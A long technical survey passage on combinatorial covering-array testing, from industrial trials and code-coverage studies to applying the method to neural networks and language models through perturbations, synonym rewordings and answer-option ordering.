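Defenders of covering arrays have mostly agreed that covering pairs alone is not enough. *Combinatorial Software Testing* recommends higher strengths for complex applications, because a test set designed to cover only pairs is unlikely to contain a particular combination of four values. Montanez and colleagues cited criticism by Bach and Schroeder as a reason for publishing their browser results, but the study doesn't answer that criticism because it compared arrays with exhaustive tests, not random ones. Ten years after the first papers, Ghandehari, Czerwonka and colleagues (2014), in *An Empirical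 Comparison of Combinatorial and Random Testing*, still described the published comparisons as conflicting. Some of this conflict probably comes from the choice of programs, since arrays do better on systems with few parameters or tight constraints, while neither method has much advantage on large systems with few constraints.

### Trials in industry

Most companies that adopt covering arrays are replacing tests that people wrote by hand, so a comparison with random tests is of little use to them. *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports the results of trials that Justin Hunter ran on ten projects at six companies. In each project, two small teams tested the same application at the same time. One team chose its tests in the usual way, from requirements and use cases sketched on whiteboards, and the other used a tool to generate pairwise tests.

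Across ten projects, the pairwise teams found 2.4 times as many defects per hour as the manual teams, and 13% more defects in total. They found every defect that the manual teams found, and in five of the projects they found more.

Hunter, one of the article's four authors, later founded Hexawise, which sells a combinatorial testing tool. The article doesn't describe how he assigned testers to teams or chose the ten projects. A more enthusiastic or more skilled team could account for part of the difference. The tool may also have helped by saving the time the other teams spent writing tests, which a random test generator would have saved too.

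The article also calculates that 13 tests that find nine of ten defects are 71 times as productive per test as 1,024 exhaustive tests that find all ten. This is a poor way to compare test sets because it rewards stopping early. By the same measure, a single test that found one defect would be 102 times as productive as the exhaustive tests, despite missing the other nine.

### Why one array is a small sample

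Tools can build many different arrays of the same strength for the same system, and some work better than others. In *On Use of Coverage Metrics in Assessing Effectiveness of Combinatorial Test Designs*, Czerwonka used the PICT tool to generate 100 arrays of each strength from 1 to 5 for each of four Windows 7 command-line programs. He measured the percentage of each program's branches and statements that the tests ran, and left the study of faults for later work.

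The gains from higher strength varied widely between programs. For attrib, which sets file attributes, median branch coverage rose with each increase in strength, from 52% at strength 1 to 63% at strength 5. For fc, which compares files, some pairwise arrays of 81 tests ran 68% of the branches, as many as any array of strength 5, which took about 3,600 tests. For the search program findstr, the best pairwise arrays ran 60.9% of the branches with about 126 tests, the same share that every array of strength 5 ran with more than 10,000.

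Of the 100 strength-3 arrays for findstr, each with about 650 tests, 24 ran fewer branches than the worst pairwise array, and two ran only 41% of branches. Czerwonka did not establish why, but he advised testers to generate several arrays of the same strength to avoid relying on an unlucky one.

The same advice applies to experiments. The deadlock study used one array at each strength, so its results for covering arrays come from only three arrays. Within any one strength, Czerwonka found no relation between an array's size and the share of code it ran. For attrib, though, larger sets ran more code when he pooled strengths 2 to 5. He suggested that, at least for some programs, higher strengths may help mainly because they produce large and varied sets of tests. Large random sets are also varied, so a fair comparison has to use covering arrays and random sets of equal size.

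### Predicting how many faults a set will find

To compare ways of scoring a set of tests, Qin and colleagues used five command-line programs, including grep and gzip, with 715 planted faults, and three larger systems (BusyBox, the Drupal website manager and the Linux kernel) with 197 real faults that developers had confirmed and fixed. They generated sets of 2 to 50 tests, some purely at random and some by repeatedly choosing, from 30 random candidates, the one that differed most from the tests already chosen. None of the sets was built as a covering array. (The counts for the eight programs add up to 270,424, not the stated 295,624. The paper mentions nine programs in places, so the total may include one that it later dropped.)

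The share of triples that a test set contained predicted the faults it found better than the share of pairs or of larger combinations, accounting on average for 59% of the variation. Even small sets contain nearly all the pairs but very few of the larger combinations, so those shares differ little from one set to another. This is a reason to compare small test sets by their share of triples, but it does not show that arrays of strength 3 are the best ones to run.

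The average combines very different results from different programs. Coverage accounted for about 95% of the variation in one set-up of grep but only 4% in one set-up of gzip. It accounted for about 81% in the Linux kernel when the researchers used all 104 options in their model. But they counted a test as detecting a kernel fault if it contained a combination known to trigger that fault. Tests that contain more combinations will nearly always contain more of the ones that trigger faults, so a strong relation was almost certain.

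The size of the test sets also matters, because a set of 50 tests contains more triples than a set of five and finds more faults simply by having more chances. Some of the 59% must come from this. The pooled figure doesn't show how well coverage predicts faults among sets of the same size, which a tester choosing between two sets of 30 tests would want to know.

Qin and colleagues preferred this simple measure to a weighted one that combines several strengths. The weighted measure did slightly better on one of their two statistics. For the other, the paper repeats the weighted measure's figures from the first, almost certainly by mistake, so their preference is not well supported. Still, the two measures are so close that a tester would lose little by using the simple one.

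The input model can matter more than any of these choices. In *On the Impact of Input Models on the Fault Detection Capabilities*, Baumann, Koroglu and Wotawa argue from experiments with planted faults that how a tester abstracts the inputs has a notable effect on how many faults the tests detect. Researchers' models of grep, for example, vary widely. Qu and colleagues used seven parameters, with 6,912 combinations. Petke and colleagues used nine, with 207,360 combinations before applying 83 constraints, and Ghandehari and colleagues used 15, with about 518 million. Even an exhaustive test of the smallest model leaves out at least eight characteristics that the largest one includes.

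## Applying the method to neural networks and language models

Testers who model grep differently still start from the same manual, which lists the program's options. A neural network that names the object in a photograph has no such list. Its only input is a grid of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel. A tester could make every pixel a parameter, but the tests would be useless. For a black-and-white picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the exact formula for on/off parameters shows that 20 tests cover every combination of values for any two pixels. One of the 20 pictures would be plain black, and the other 19 would look like television static.

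The tester has to decide what to vary, and researchers have made very different choices. The mathematics of the covering array is the same whatever they vary, but what its coverage guarantee means depends on that choice.

### Features of a scene

For a driving system, the obvious parameters are driving conditions. A tester might list five kinds of weather, four kinds of light and six kinds of road. These make 120 combinations, but 30 well-chosen ones are enough to cover every pair of conditions. For each one, the tester finds or generates a picture with a pedestrian and checks whether the system detects the pedestrian.

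A row of the pump's array fixed nearly everything that affected the result, but a row such as "heavy rain, night, roundabout" fits millions of pictures, which differ in where the pedestrian stands, what they are wearing and whether there is a bus behind them. If the system misses the pedestrian in 10% of rainy night scenes, the tester needs 29 such pictures for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, as with the pump's intermittent fault. The pictures must all be different, because a network of this kind normally gives the same answer to the same picture every time.

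The array guarantees only that the tests include at least one picture for each pair of listed features. A failure that depends on an unlisted feature, such as a low sun shining into the camera or a sticker on a road sign, will appear only by chance.

### Damage to a picture

A tester can also start from a picture that the model handles correctly and apply a slight perturbation, such as blurring. Mild perturbations should not change the right answer, so the tester already has an oracle. *TestifAI* (2026) describes covering arrays whose parameters are kinds of perturbation and whose values are levels of severity. *TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Chandrasekaran and colleagues as showing that combined perturbations can expose failures that separate ones do not.

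In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) tested four models that answer questions about pictures. They damaged the pictures in five ways (blur, noise, compression, brightness and contrast) and the questions in five ways, such as adding typing errors and the character confusions that scanning software makes. Each kind of damage had four levels, so pairing picture damage with question damage gives 20 × 20 = 400 combinations. They ran all 400 for 1,500 questions on each model, along with the undamaged versions and each kind of damage alone.

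Their design shows how much pairwise coverage depends on the input model. If the picture has a single parameter with 20 values, each combining one of five kinds of damage with one of four levels (such as "blur at level 3"), and the question has a similar parameter, covering every pair takes all 400 combinations. If kind and level are separate parameters, there are four parameters, and 25 tests cover every pair. These tests combine each kind of picture damage with each kind of question damage, but at only one of the 16 possible pairs of levels.

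In one case, the model Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "black" when either the picture was slightly blurred or the question contained a few scanning errors, but it answered "brown" when both were present. It had answered the same question correctly in all 40 tests with one kind of damage and all 25 tests that combined two kinds at the highest level. Of the 540 questions that Qwen2.5-VL answered correctly without damage and with each kind of damage alone, it got 28.7% wrong in at least one of the 400 combinations, although only about 0.5% of the individual runs failed. Of the questions it also answered correctly in all 25 tests at the highest level, it still got 14% wrong in at least one other combination.

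A question can survive severe damage and fail under mild damage because Wan and Wang generated each level separately, so the typing errors at level 4 can fall on different letters from those at level 2. A test at level 2 therefore covers only one of a great many possible misspellings. Most of the failures were real. About 90% recurred when the researchers ran them again, and fewer than 1% of comparable passing tests turned into failures. The researchers also re-examined 71 failures by hand and confirmed 57. Most of the doubtful ones were disputes over synonyms, reference answers or format.

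### Labels, compressed pictures and neurons

Some models list everything in a photograph, and testers can use the labels as the parameters. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) describe one such method, LV-CIT, in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*. It covers combinations of labels with composite pictures. The tester knows what each picture contains, so the model's answers are easy to check.

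The number of tests depends on how many objects fit in a picture. If a model has 80 labels, each either present or absent, ten pictures would cover every pair of values, but most of them would need more than 40 objects. If a picture can hold only four objects, it pairs each label with just three others, so each label must appear in at least 27 pictures to be paired with the other 79. The set therefore needs at least 80 × 27 / 4 = 540 pictures. These test whether the model can recognise a dog next to an umbrella, but not a dog half hidden behind one, unless the tester also varies the layout. A failure may also come from the artificial look of the composite rather than the combination of objects.

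CIT4DNN, which Dola and colleagues published in 2024, takes its parameters from a second network, a variational autoencoder, that learns to compress pictures into a short list of numbers and to rebuild pictures from such lists. The tester divides each number's range into classes, builds a covering array over the classes, and turns each row into a picture with the autoencoder. These pictures look far more realistic than the static from the pixel array.

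The numbers that the second network turns into images have no assigned meanings. One of them might mix the thickness of a handwritten digit with its slant, so the pairs of ranges that the array covers don't correspond to anything a user of the system would recognise. The array also covers only what the second network can generate. If that network learned from daytime photographs, an array with 100% coverage might not contain a single night scene. *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025), which proposes a rival method, argues that CIT4DNN concentrates on rare inputs and does not target the model's weaknesses. The second criticism applies to any covering array, because it is built without regard to where failures are likely. It matters most when the tester can run only a few tests.

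An older approach, from *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems* (Ma et al., 2018), treats the neurons inside the network as the parameters. Each neuron is either active or inactive for a given input, and the tester measures which combinations of these states the tests have produced. This is white-box testing, and the tester can't set the parameters directly. A layer of 100 neurons has 19,800 pairs of values. To cover a missing pair, the tester has to search for an input that produces it, without knowing whether one exists.

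Full coverage would show that the network had been in every pair of internal states, which has no clear connection with wrong answers. Wan and Wang cite a later evaluation in which higher neuron coverage was not reliably associated with finding more defects. Arif and colleagues used several coverage measures to guide a search for the most informative kinds of damage to pictures. The best measure found 90% of the targets under one definition of similarity between damaged and original pictures, and 99% under another. A measure based on the most active neurons found about half under the first definition. Their own method found 99% under both. These coverage measures count neurons one at a time, so the result is only indirect evidence about combinations. Researchers are still studying the idea, and *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) examines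 whether neuron coverage helps to find errors in models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA.

### Combinations in the training data

A learned model gets its behaviour from examples, so a tester can check which combinations those examples contain. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) measures a dataset the way testers measure an existing set of tests, by the share of valid t-way combinations that appear in it. The tester can also calculate the difference between the test data and the training data, which is the share of combinations in the test data that are missing from the training data. The driving example has 74 pairs of features. If the test pictures contain 60 of these pairs and the training pictures lack three of the 60, the difference is 5%.

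If one photograph in a million shows a snowy night, the dataset counts as covering snow at night, though a model trained on it has probably learned little from that one example. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (2018) therefore looks for combinations with too few examples, not just those with none. One new example can fill several gaps, just as one test covers many pairs, so the paper gives a method for choosing a small set of new examples, and it notes that many of the gaps don't matter.

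A model may handle a combination that is missing from its training data. For example, a model trained on snow by day and rain by night may handle snow at night well. Combinatorial coverage is therefore more useful for showing where to test than for identifying faults. There is some evidence that it also helps with training. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) reports an earlier finding that a dataset with greater coverage produced a better model.

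Combinatorial coverage works best when the data have meaningful features. If the features are pixels, shifting a picture slightly to the left changes most of its combinations of pixel values but not what it shows. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) addresses this by first transforming the data so that similar items lie close together, which makes the coverage measures better at predicting classification errors.

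### Words and parts of a prompt

A tester can treat each word of a language model's input as a parameter and the word's synonyms as its values. Garn, Kampel and Leithner did this in *Applying Pairwise Combinatorial Testing to Large Language Model Testing* (2023). They reworded yes-or-no questions from the public collection BoolQ, covering every pair of synonyms for different words, and ran the new questions on two models of the time, T5 and LLaMA. They assumed that the rewording did not change the meaning, so the known answer remained correct. According to Perko, Nica and Wotawa, in *Using Combinatorial Testing for Prompt Engineering of LLMs in Medicine* (2024), the accuracy was roughly the same as on the original questions.

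A model's average score can stay the same even when many of its answers change, because newly correct answers can offset newly wrong ones. *KomMKonLLM*, a dataset released in 2025, measures consistency, the share of reworded questions that get the same answer as the original. The example data cover 27 questions and six models, including Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1, with at most three synonyms for each word and arrays of strength 2. Checking consistency doesn't require knowing the right answer, but a model that answers "yes" to everything gets a perfect score.

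The method also depends on the quality of the synonyms. In the question "Is a light year a unit of time?", a dictionary may list "bright" as a synonym for "light", and a model that changes its answer after that substitution has not made an error. Even with good synonyms, the array guarantees only that every pair of the listed words appears together in some version of that sentence. It does not vary the order of the words, the length of the question or what the user said earlier in the conversation.

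Perko and colleagues used parts of the prompt as parameters. They varied how the prompt introduced a patient's symptoms, what kind of diagnosis it asked for, whether it mentioned age and gender, and how long the answer should be. This gives 192 possible prompts, and 24 of them cover every pair of parameter values. They ran the 24 on GPT-4o for one patient, a woman with a painless breast lump and discharge, and compared the diagnoses with three from a symptom checker that medical professionals maintain. Only one prompt produced all three, and it asked for the ten most likely diagnoses.

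The scoring partly explains this result. A prompt that asked for one diagnosis could match at most one of the three, however good the answer, while a prompt that asked for ten had ten chances. The experiment still shows how quickly testing becomes expensive. Perko and colleagues estimated that running all 192 prompts on a public collection of 134,530 patient descriptions would cost about $206,000 at the prices of the time, compared with about $26,000 for the 24.

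### The order of the options

The order of the options in a multiple-choice question should not affect the answer. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues (2025) tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model that was already old by then, using eight subjects from MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions. Four options have 24 possible orders. The researchers used six, chosen with a sequence covering array so that any three options appear in every possible relative order across the six. They asked each question in its original order and in the six new ones, and counted a failure if any of the six answers differed from the answer to the original.

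| Subject | Correct in the original order | At least one answer changed | At least three of six changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 88% | 21% | 10% |
| US foreign policy | 86% | 29% | 13% |
| Geography | 83% | 30% | 14% |
| Prehistory | 73% | 45% | 26% |
| Philosophy | 72% | 50% | 25% |
| Business ethics | 63% | 63% | 39% |
| College computer science | 54% | 79% | 51% |
| Algebra | 21% | 98% | 85% |

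Across all eight subjects, 678 of 1,465 questions (46%) failed. Answers changed more often in subjects where the model was less accurate. A model that guessed at random would fail this test on nearly every question, so the algebra figure mostly shows that GPT-3.5 Turbo was guessing. The 21% for marketing, where the model usually answered correctly, is better evidence of the effect of order.

For four subjects, Chandrasekaran and colleagues also ran the other orders. The six orders in their array had found between 78% and 100% of the questions that all 23 new orders together found, for example 63 of 70 in business ethics. The researchers did not compare the array with six orders picked at random, so the result doesn't show that the array works better than random selection.

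The array covers every relative order of any three options, but it does not put every option in every position, which is probably what a tester wants. In the six printed orders, only A and D appear second, and only B and C appear third. Even with the original order included, C is never second. If a model wrongly chose C only when it was second, these tests would miss the error. Rotating the options (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC) puts every option in every position with only four orders, but it covers only three of the six relative orders of any three options. Some research suggests that language models prefer certain positions, so rotation may be the better choice.

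Chandrasekaran and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes gave different answers even when the order stayed the same, and they suggested arrays that repeat each combination. If the order had no effect but each answer had a 5% chance of differing at random, about 26% of questions would fail the six-order test and 69% would fail with 23 orders. The real increase was much smaller (from 29 to about 37 questions in US foreign policy), so random variation of this size did not affect all questions equally. It could still explain many changes on the questions where the model was unsure. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) reports that reordering changes the answer of a closed model (one that outsiders can use only through its maker's service) about as often as asking again in the same order does. A tester needs to measure both rates before attributing changes to the order.

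### Results on newer models

More capable models change their answers less often, but they still change some. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) rotated the answer options of 1,140 MMLU questions. GPT-4.1 mini changed its answer on 20% of the questions and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 23%. Both are small models from 2025. On easier school science questions, the figures were 6% and 8%. When GPT-4.1 mini was told to reason before answering, its MMLU accuracy rose by seven percentage points and the share of answers it changed fell by seven.

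The number of options may greatly affect how sensitive a model is to their order. In *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) tested ten models that choose from a list, for example to decide which department should handle a customer's request. Their worst-case accuracy counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in every order of the options they tried. For OpenAI's Decisions API, worst-case accuracy was 97.8% of average accuracy with four options but 44.2% with 151.

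However, they tried as many orders as there were options, so each question had four chances to go wrong in the first test and 151 in the second. A model that erred at random in 0.54% of orders, regardless of the number of options, would keep 98.4% of its accuracy in the first test and 44.4% in the second. So the drop does not by itself show that longer lists make the model more sensitive to order. Liu and colleagues also define a measure that avoids this problem, the share of pairs of orders that give different answers.

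Their most effective remedy was to change the model's design so that it reads each option without seeing the others. The answer then cannot depend on the order of the options, so testers no longer need to include order as a parameter. When they applied the change to their own small model without retraining, accuracy fell by 1.1 points. But when Hanna and Feng asked models to score each option separately, accuracy fell by 12 to 23 points on questions with options such as "all of the above".

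The evidence on how rewording affects recent models is mixed. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 answered 98.9% of the basic questions correctly but was consistent across reformulations for only 86.6% of them. The figures for GPT-5.4-mini were 98.9% and 60.3%. Simple changes, such as switching to the passive voice, caused the fewest problems for most models. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five model families, including GPT-5.5, each gave both versions of a paraphrased scenario the same moral verdict in at least nine of ten pairs. Ten pairs are too few to rule out a failure rate of 20%. These studies did not use covering arrays, but a synonym array would be used to find the same kind of failure. The results on the logic questions suggest that testers should vary structure as well as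 vocabulary.

*Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026) tested 18 models that accept both pictures and text. By its measure, changing the order of mixed pictures and text had about three times the effect of changing the order of answer options. A tester who varied only the order of the options would have missed the larger effect.

### Searching for failures instead

A covering array fixes its tests in advance, but tests can also be chosen one after another based on earlier results. Wan and Wang's data allow a direct comparison of the two approaches because they had already run all 400 combinations and knew which questions failed. The table shows the share of those questions that each approach would have found with 25 tests per question.

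| Model | Random | Pairwise array | Strongest damage first | Order learned from other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 46% | 51% | 61% | 66% |
| LLaVA | 40% | 55% | 68% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 43% | 53% | 65% | 80% |
| Qwen3-VL | 44% | 57% | 68% | 80% |

The arrays' figures are averages over 64 arrays, and even the best of the 64 did worse than starting with the strongest damage. Both approaches combine every kind of picture damage with every kind of question damage, but the arrays also spread the tests over mild and severe levels, and severe damage causes more failures. Part of the arrays' lead over random tests may also come from strong damage, because Wan and Wang replaced any test that duplicated an earlier one (some typing errors leave a short question unchanged) with the next-strongest damage.

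The last column uses the failures of the other three models to decide which combinations to try first. This works because the models tend to fail on similar combinations. For example, blur with keyboard errors was the worst pairing for both Qwen models. Gathering the other models' results takes between 327,000 and 420,000 runs, so the approach suits a company that has already tested earlier models. If a new model has a weakness that none of the earlier ones had, the learned order may put the combinations that expose it last.

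*Hallucination-R1* (2026) found that attacks can carry over between models in a similar way. Paraphrases from a generator trained against one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, also made larger models, including GPT-5, give wrong answers to questions they had previously answered correctly.

TESTNAV searches without any such history. Arif and colleagues combined four kinds of damage to the input, each at six levels including none, which gives 1,296 combinations. They wanted combinations that greatly reduced a model's accuracy while keeping the input close to the original. More damage usually means less similarity, so they looked for every combination that no other beat on both counts. There were 12 to 30 of these, depending on the task and the measure of similarity. TESTNAV starts by trying 110 random combinations, keeps the best, mixes and alters them to make new ones, and repeats.

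TESTNAV found all the targets after trying between 36% and 89% of the 1,296 combinations, or about 460 to 1,160. A pairwise array for the same parameters needs 37 tests, but it has a 3% chance of including any particular combination, so it would contain about one of 27 targets. Arif and colleagues did not include covering arrays in their comparison. Simpler searches did better than TESTNAV in some cases, especially on paraphrases. The models were small and old. The one that wrote code solved only 23% and 32% of the tasks before the researchers damaged the instructions, so there was little room for the damage to show an effect.

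Each of TESTNAV's tests runs one combination of damage on a whole set of inputs, up to 10,000 pictures, and records the average loss of accuracy. In Wan and Wang's data, more than a quarter of the questions failed at least once, although the average failure rate was 0.5%. A search guided by the average would tend to ignore combinations that affect only a few inputs, even if each combination affects different ones.

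A tester can use both methods. For the driving system, they could first run the 30 scene descriptions, which cover every pair of listed features, and then search for more failures among scenes like the ones where the system did worst.

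## Whether failures of learned models also need only a few inputs

A covering array of scene features, distortions or synonyms is a good way to test a learned model if most of the model's failures depend on only a few of those items at once. Failure records support this assumption for programs that people write, probably because an if statement rarely tests more than a few variables. A neural network instead multiplies the numbers in its input by weights, adds up the results, and repeats this through many layers, so any answer could in principle depend on the whole input. Researchers have to find out by experiment how often this happens.

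### Counting conditions when failure is a rate

The infusion pump delivered too little whenever the flow was high and the battery was low, so its FTFI number was 2. A driving system may miss the pedestrian in some rainy night scenes and not in others. Suppose a tester measures how often this happens:

| Scene | Pictures in which the system misses the pedestrian |
|---|---|
| Clear day | 1% |
| Rain by day | 3% |
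| Clear night | 4% |
| Rain at night | 12% |
| Rain at night on a roundabout | 30% |

If the tester counts any rate above 10% as a failure, rain and night together are enough to trigger a failure, and the FTFI number is 2. With a limit of 20%, the roundabout is also necessary and the number is 3. With a limit of 2%, rain alone is enough and the number is 1. The tester therefore has to choose the limit before counting, and then needs enough pictures to tell whether each scene's rate is above it. Telling a true rate of 12% from one of 10% takes about 1,000 pictures.

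A tester can avoid setting a limit by counting conditions for one failing picture at a time, removing the rain, then the darkness, to see which change corrects the answer. Each failing picture then has its own FTFI number, and the tester reports how the numbers are distributed. This method requires a way to remove the rain from a picture without changing anything else.

Inputs to language models have far more features to vary. If each word of a 300-word film review is a feature that the tester can keep or hide, there are 44,850 pairs of words and about 4.5 million triples. Even so, by the earlier argument about random tests, about 2,000 random versions of the review are enough to include every pattern of kept and hidden words for any six positions. If no failure depended on more than six words, a tester could check one review very thoroughly with this small number of tests.

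### Interaction order is a different measure

Most research on combinations of inputs in neural networks measures interaction order, which is roughly how many features act jointly on the output. A low interaction order does not imply a low FTFI number, or vice versa.

The radio component with eight small losses had an FTFI number of 8, but its interaction order is 1 because each loss was the same whatever the other conditions were. A pairwise array can therefore miss a failure even at the lowest interaction order.

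Suppose a program that classifies film reviews fails whenever a review contains any of ten rare words. One word is enough, so the FTFI number is 1. But the words' effects aren't additive, because a second rare word changes nothing once one is present. A formula that reproduces this behaviour exactly needs a term for every pair of the words, every triple, and so on up to all ten, so the interaction order is 10.

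### Predicting three distortions from two

*TestifAI* provides the best evidence that low strengths are enough for learned models. It examines whether tests with one or two distortions, such as blur, brightness changes or typing errors, can predict a model's accuracy under three or four.

The researchers used five tasks: recognising handwritten digits, classifying small photographs, finding objects in driving scenes, reading traffic signs, and judging whether two questions mean the same thing. Each distortion had six levels of severity, including none, so three distortions make 216 combinations: one with no distortion, 15 with one, 75 with two and 125 with all three. The researchers ran the 91 combinations with at most two distortions and used the results to train a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each predict an outcome through a series of yes-or-no questions about the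 severity levels. They then ran the other 125 to check the predictions.

If the distortions acted independently, a model that is right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time under three separate distortions would be right 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% of the time under all three. The researchers used a random forest instead of multiplying because distortions often affect one another.

The average error was below 7% when the combinations were grouped into regions, such as "all three distortions mild". With four distortions there are 1,296 combinations, and 171 (13%) have at most two distortions. Training on those gave errors comparable to those for three distortions. Training on the combinations with the fewest distortions also worked better than training on the same number of random ones. So for these tasks, most of the accuracy loss under three or four distortions can be predicted from the effects of one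 or two.

The errors for individual combinations were larger. More than 90% of the 216 predictions were within ten percentage points of the true accuracy, but the forest had been trained on the results for 91 of them. Up to 21 of the other 125 (17%) could therefore have been off by more than ten points. The training data included nothing from the region where all three distortions were at level 3 or higher, and the error there reached 10.9 points.

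A random forest averages results from its training data, so it can't predict an accuracy lower than the lowest in that data. In the example with 50.4%, the three pairs would have accuracies of 72%, 63% and 56%, and a forest trained on nothing lower could not predict below 56%. This method is therefore likely to overestimate accuracy where severe distortions combine, and for a tester an overestimate is more dangerous than an underestimate. The paper doesn't settle whether it did, because it defines the error as predicted minus actual accuracy but then describes a positive error as an underestimate, when by that definition it is an overestimate.

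A good prediction of average accuracy also gives little information about how many distortions a single failure needs. Suppose three distortions each have a severity from 0 to 5, and a picture fails when their total severity passes that picture's limit. If the limits are spread evenly from 0 to 15, accuracy falls in a straight line as the total rises. Tests with two distortions reach a total of 10, and extending the line from those tests predicts the accuracy under three distortions perfectly. Yet a third of the pictures have limits above 10 and fail only when all three distortions are present.

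The averages can also hide small groups of failures. If one combination of three distortions makes 50 pictures in 10,000 fail, accuracy falls by half a percentage point, well within the method's error. The researchers warn that the method's estimates may be wrong when the effects of three distortions together can't be predicted from the effects of single distortions and pairs, and they suggest spending a few tests on larger combinations. They also exclude adversarial attacks, in which someone searches for tiny changes that produce a wrong answer, because such changes don't come in meaningful levels of severity.

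### Formulas for a language model's output

Researchers measure how words act together by hiding some of the words in a text, running the model on the rest, and recording a number such as how positive the model judges the text to be. Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024) give the example "Her acting never fails to impress" in *Learning to Understand*. A language model trained to judge film reviews scored the sentence +0.98, but −0.96 when "never" was hidden. The words "never" and "fails" each lowered the score, but together they raised it.

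An invented model with simpler scores shows how to turn such results into a formula. The table gives the model's score for each way of keeping or hiding three of the words.

| Words kept | "impress" hidden | "impress" kept |
|---|---|---|
| Neither "never" nor "fails" | 0 | 2 |
| "never" | −2 | 0 |
| "fails" | −2 | 0 |
| "never" and "fails" | 2 | 4 |

Let a, b and c stand for "never", "fails" and "impress", with the value −1 if the word is kept and +1 if it is hidden. The following formula gives all eight scores:

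score = 0.5 − 0.5a − 0.5b − c + 1.5ab

With all three words kept, it gives 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1.5 = 4. Mathematicians call this a Fourier expansion. To find the coefficient of a pair, add the scores of the versions that keep both words or neither (0 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 8), subtract the scores of those that keep exactly one (−4 in all), and divide by the number of versions. This gives 12/8 = 1.5 for "never" and "fails". In general, the coefficient of a group of words T is

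F(T) = (1/2^n) × the sum over all versions of (−1)^k × score,

where n is the number of words and k is how many words of T the version keeps.

A formula for three words can have up to eight terms, but three of the coefficients here are zero, including the one for all three words. The largest group with a nonzero coefficient has two words, so the interaction order is 2. Any set of scores can be written as a formula of this kind, but with n words it may need 2^n terms. Researchers want to know how many terms matter in practice and how many words those terms involve.

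Kang and his co-authors tested this on three models that diagnosed breast cancer, judged reviews and answered multiple-choice questions. Each had about 20 features, few enough to run the model on all of the roughly one million versions of an input. They used a related expansion that always has the same interaction order as the first, but in which a term counts only when all its words are present. A few thousand terms gave an almost perfect fit, and in nearly all cases terms with few features accounted for most of the fit.

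In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to texts with hundreds of words. Their method runs the model on random versions of a text, trains decision trees to imitate its output, and converts the trees into Fourier terms. For film reviews of 256 to 512 words, and for pictures paired with captions, about 200 terms fitted the output as well as all the extracted terms did. Across their four tasks, including question answering with Llama models of 8 billion parameters, formulas with interactions fitted about 15% to 25% better than formulas with only single words. The method still needs many runs of the model, about 20,000 for a 300-word review at the largest setting they compared.

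The important terms also tended to form a hierarchy, in which removing one word from an important group left a smaller group that was also important. In the three-word example, removing either word from the pair "never" and "fails" leaves a word with a term of its own. For 20 film reviews and 20 captioned pictures, more than 80% of the smaller groups were important too.

If failures follow the same pattern, a tester can find a large combination step by step, because part of it already changes the output. A parity check is the extreme exception, since its Fourier expansion has a single term, which involves every input it checks. A combination lock does have terms with fewer inputs, but with 20 on/off settings each is about a millionth of the full effect, too small to notice. Hierarchy therefore helps only when the terms with fewer inputs are large enough to measure. Butler and colleagues measured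 hierarchy on DistilBERT and CLIP, both small models by current standards, and note that their trees do poorly when the important terms don't form a hierarchy.

Different language models also appear to share their simplest interactions. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, compared open models including Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. They gave two models the same prompt and measured how strongly each predicted a particular next word. Between 50 and 150 interaction terms were enough to closely reproduce a model's score on masked versions of a prompt. The terms two models shared mostly involved few words. Terms found in only one model tended to involve more words, and their positive and negative effects largely cancelled out.

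The cancelling terms deserve a tester's attention, although Lou and colleagues suggest they are noise. The researchers added up the effects for the complete prompt, and terms that cancel there may not cancel when a user leaves out or changes some words. If one term adds 3 and another subtracts 2.9, the net effect is 0.1, but omitting a word that only the first term needs lowers the score by 3. Failures specific to one model could well come from such terms, and testing other models first would not reveal them.

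### Interactions that depend on most of the input

Other work suggests that networks also respond to combinations that involve almost the whole input. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measures "order" differently, as the number of other features that are visible when two features act together.

Suppose a picture of a bird is divided into 100 patches, one showing the eye and another the beak. The researcher leaves some of the other 98 patches visible and hides the rest. If the network's score for "bird" is 1 with neither the eye nor the beak visible, 2 with only the eye, 2 with only the beak and 5 with both, their joint effect is 5 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 2. The researcher repeats this for many choices of visible patches and averages the results. An interaction of order 10 in this sense involves two patches and ten other visible ones.

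Deng and colleagues found the same pattern in networks for images, language, three-dimensional shapes and tables of data. Joint effects were strong when less than about 10% or more than about 90% of the input was visible, and weak in between. The pattern appeared early in training and persisted.

The researchers explain this by the number of possible surroundings, meaning the sets of other patches left visible. There are 4,753 ways to choose either 2 or 96 of the 98 other patches, but about 2.5 × 10^28 ways to choose 49. A network in training sees so many different surroundings in the middle range that the corrections it receives point in conflicting directions and mostly cancel. The researchers derived a formula for this that closely matched their measurements. The match is weaker support than it looks, because they improved it by replacing the number of input features in the formula with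 a much smaller number.

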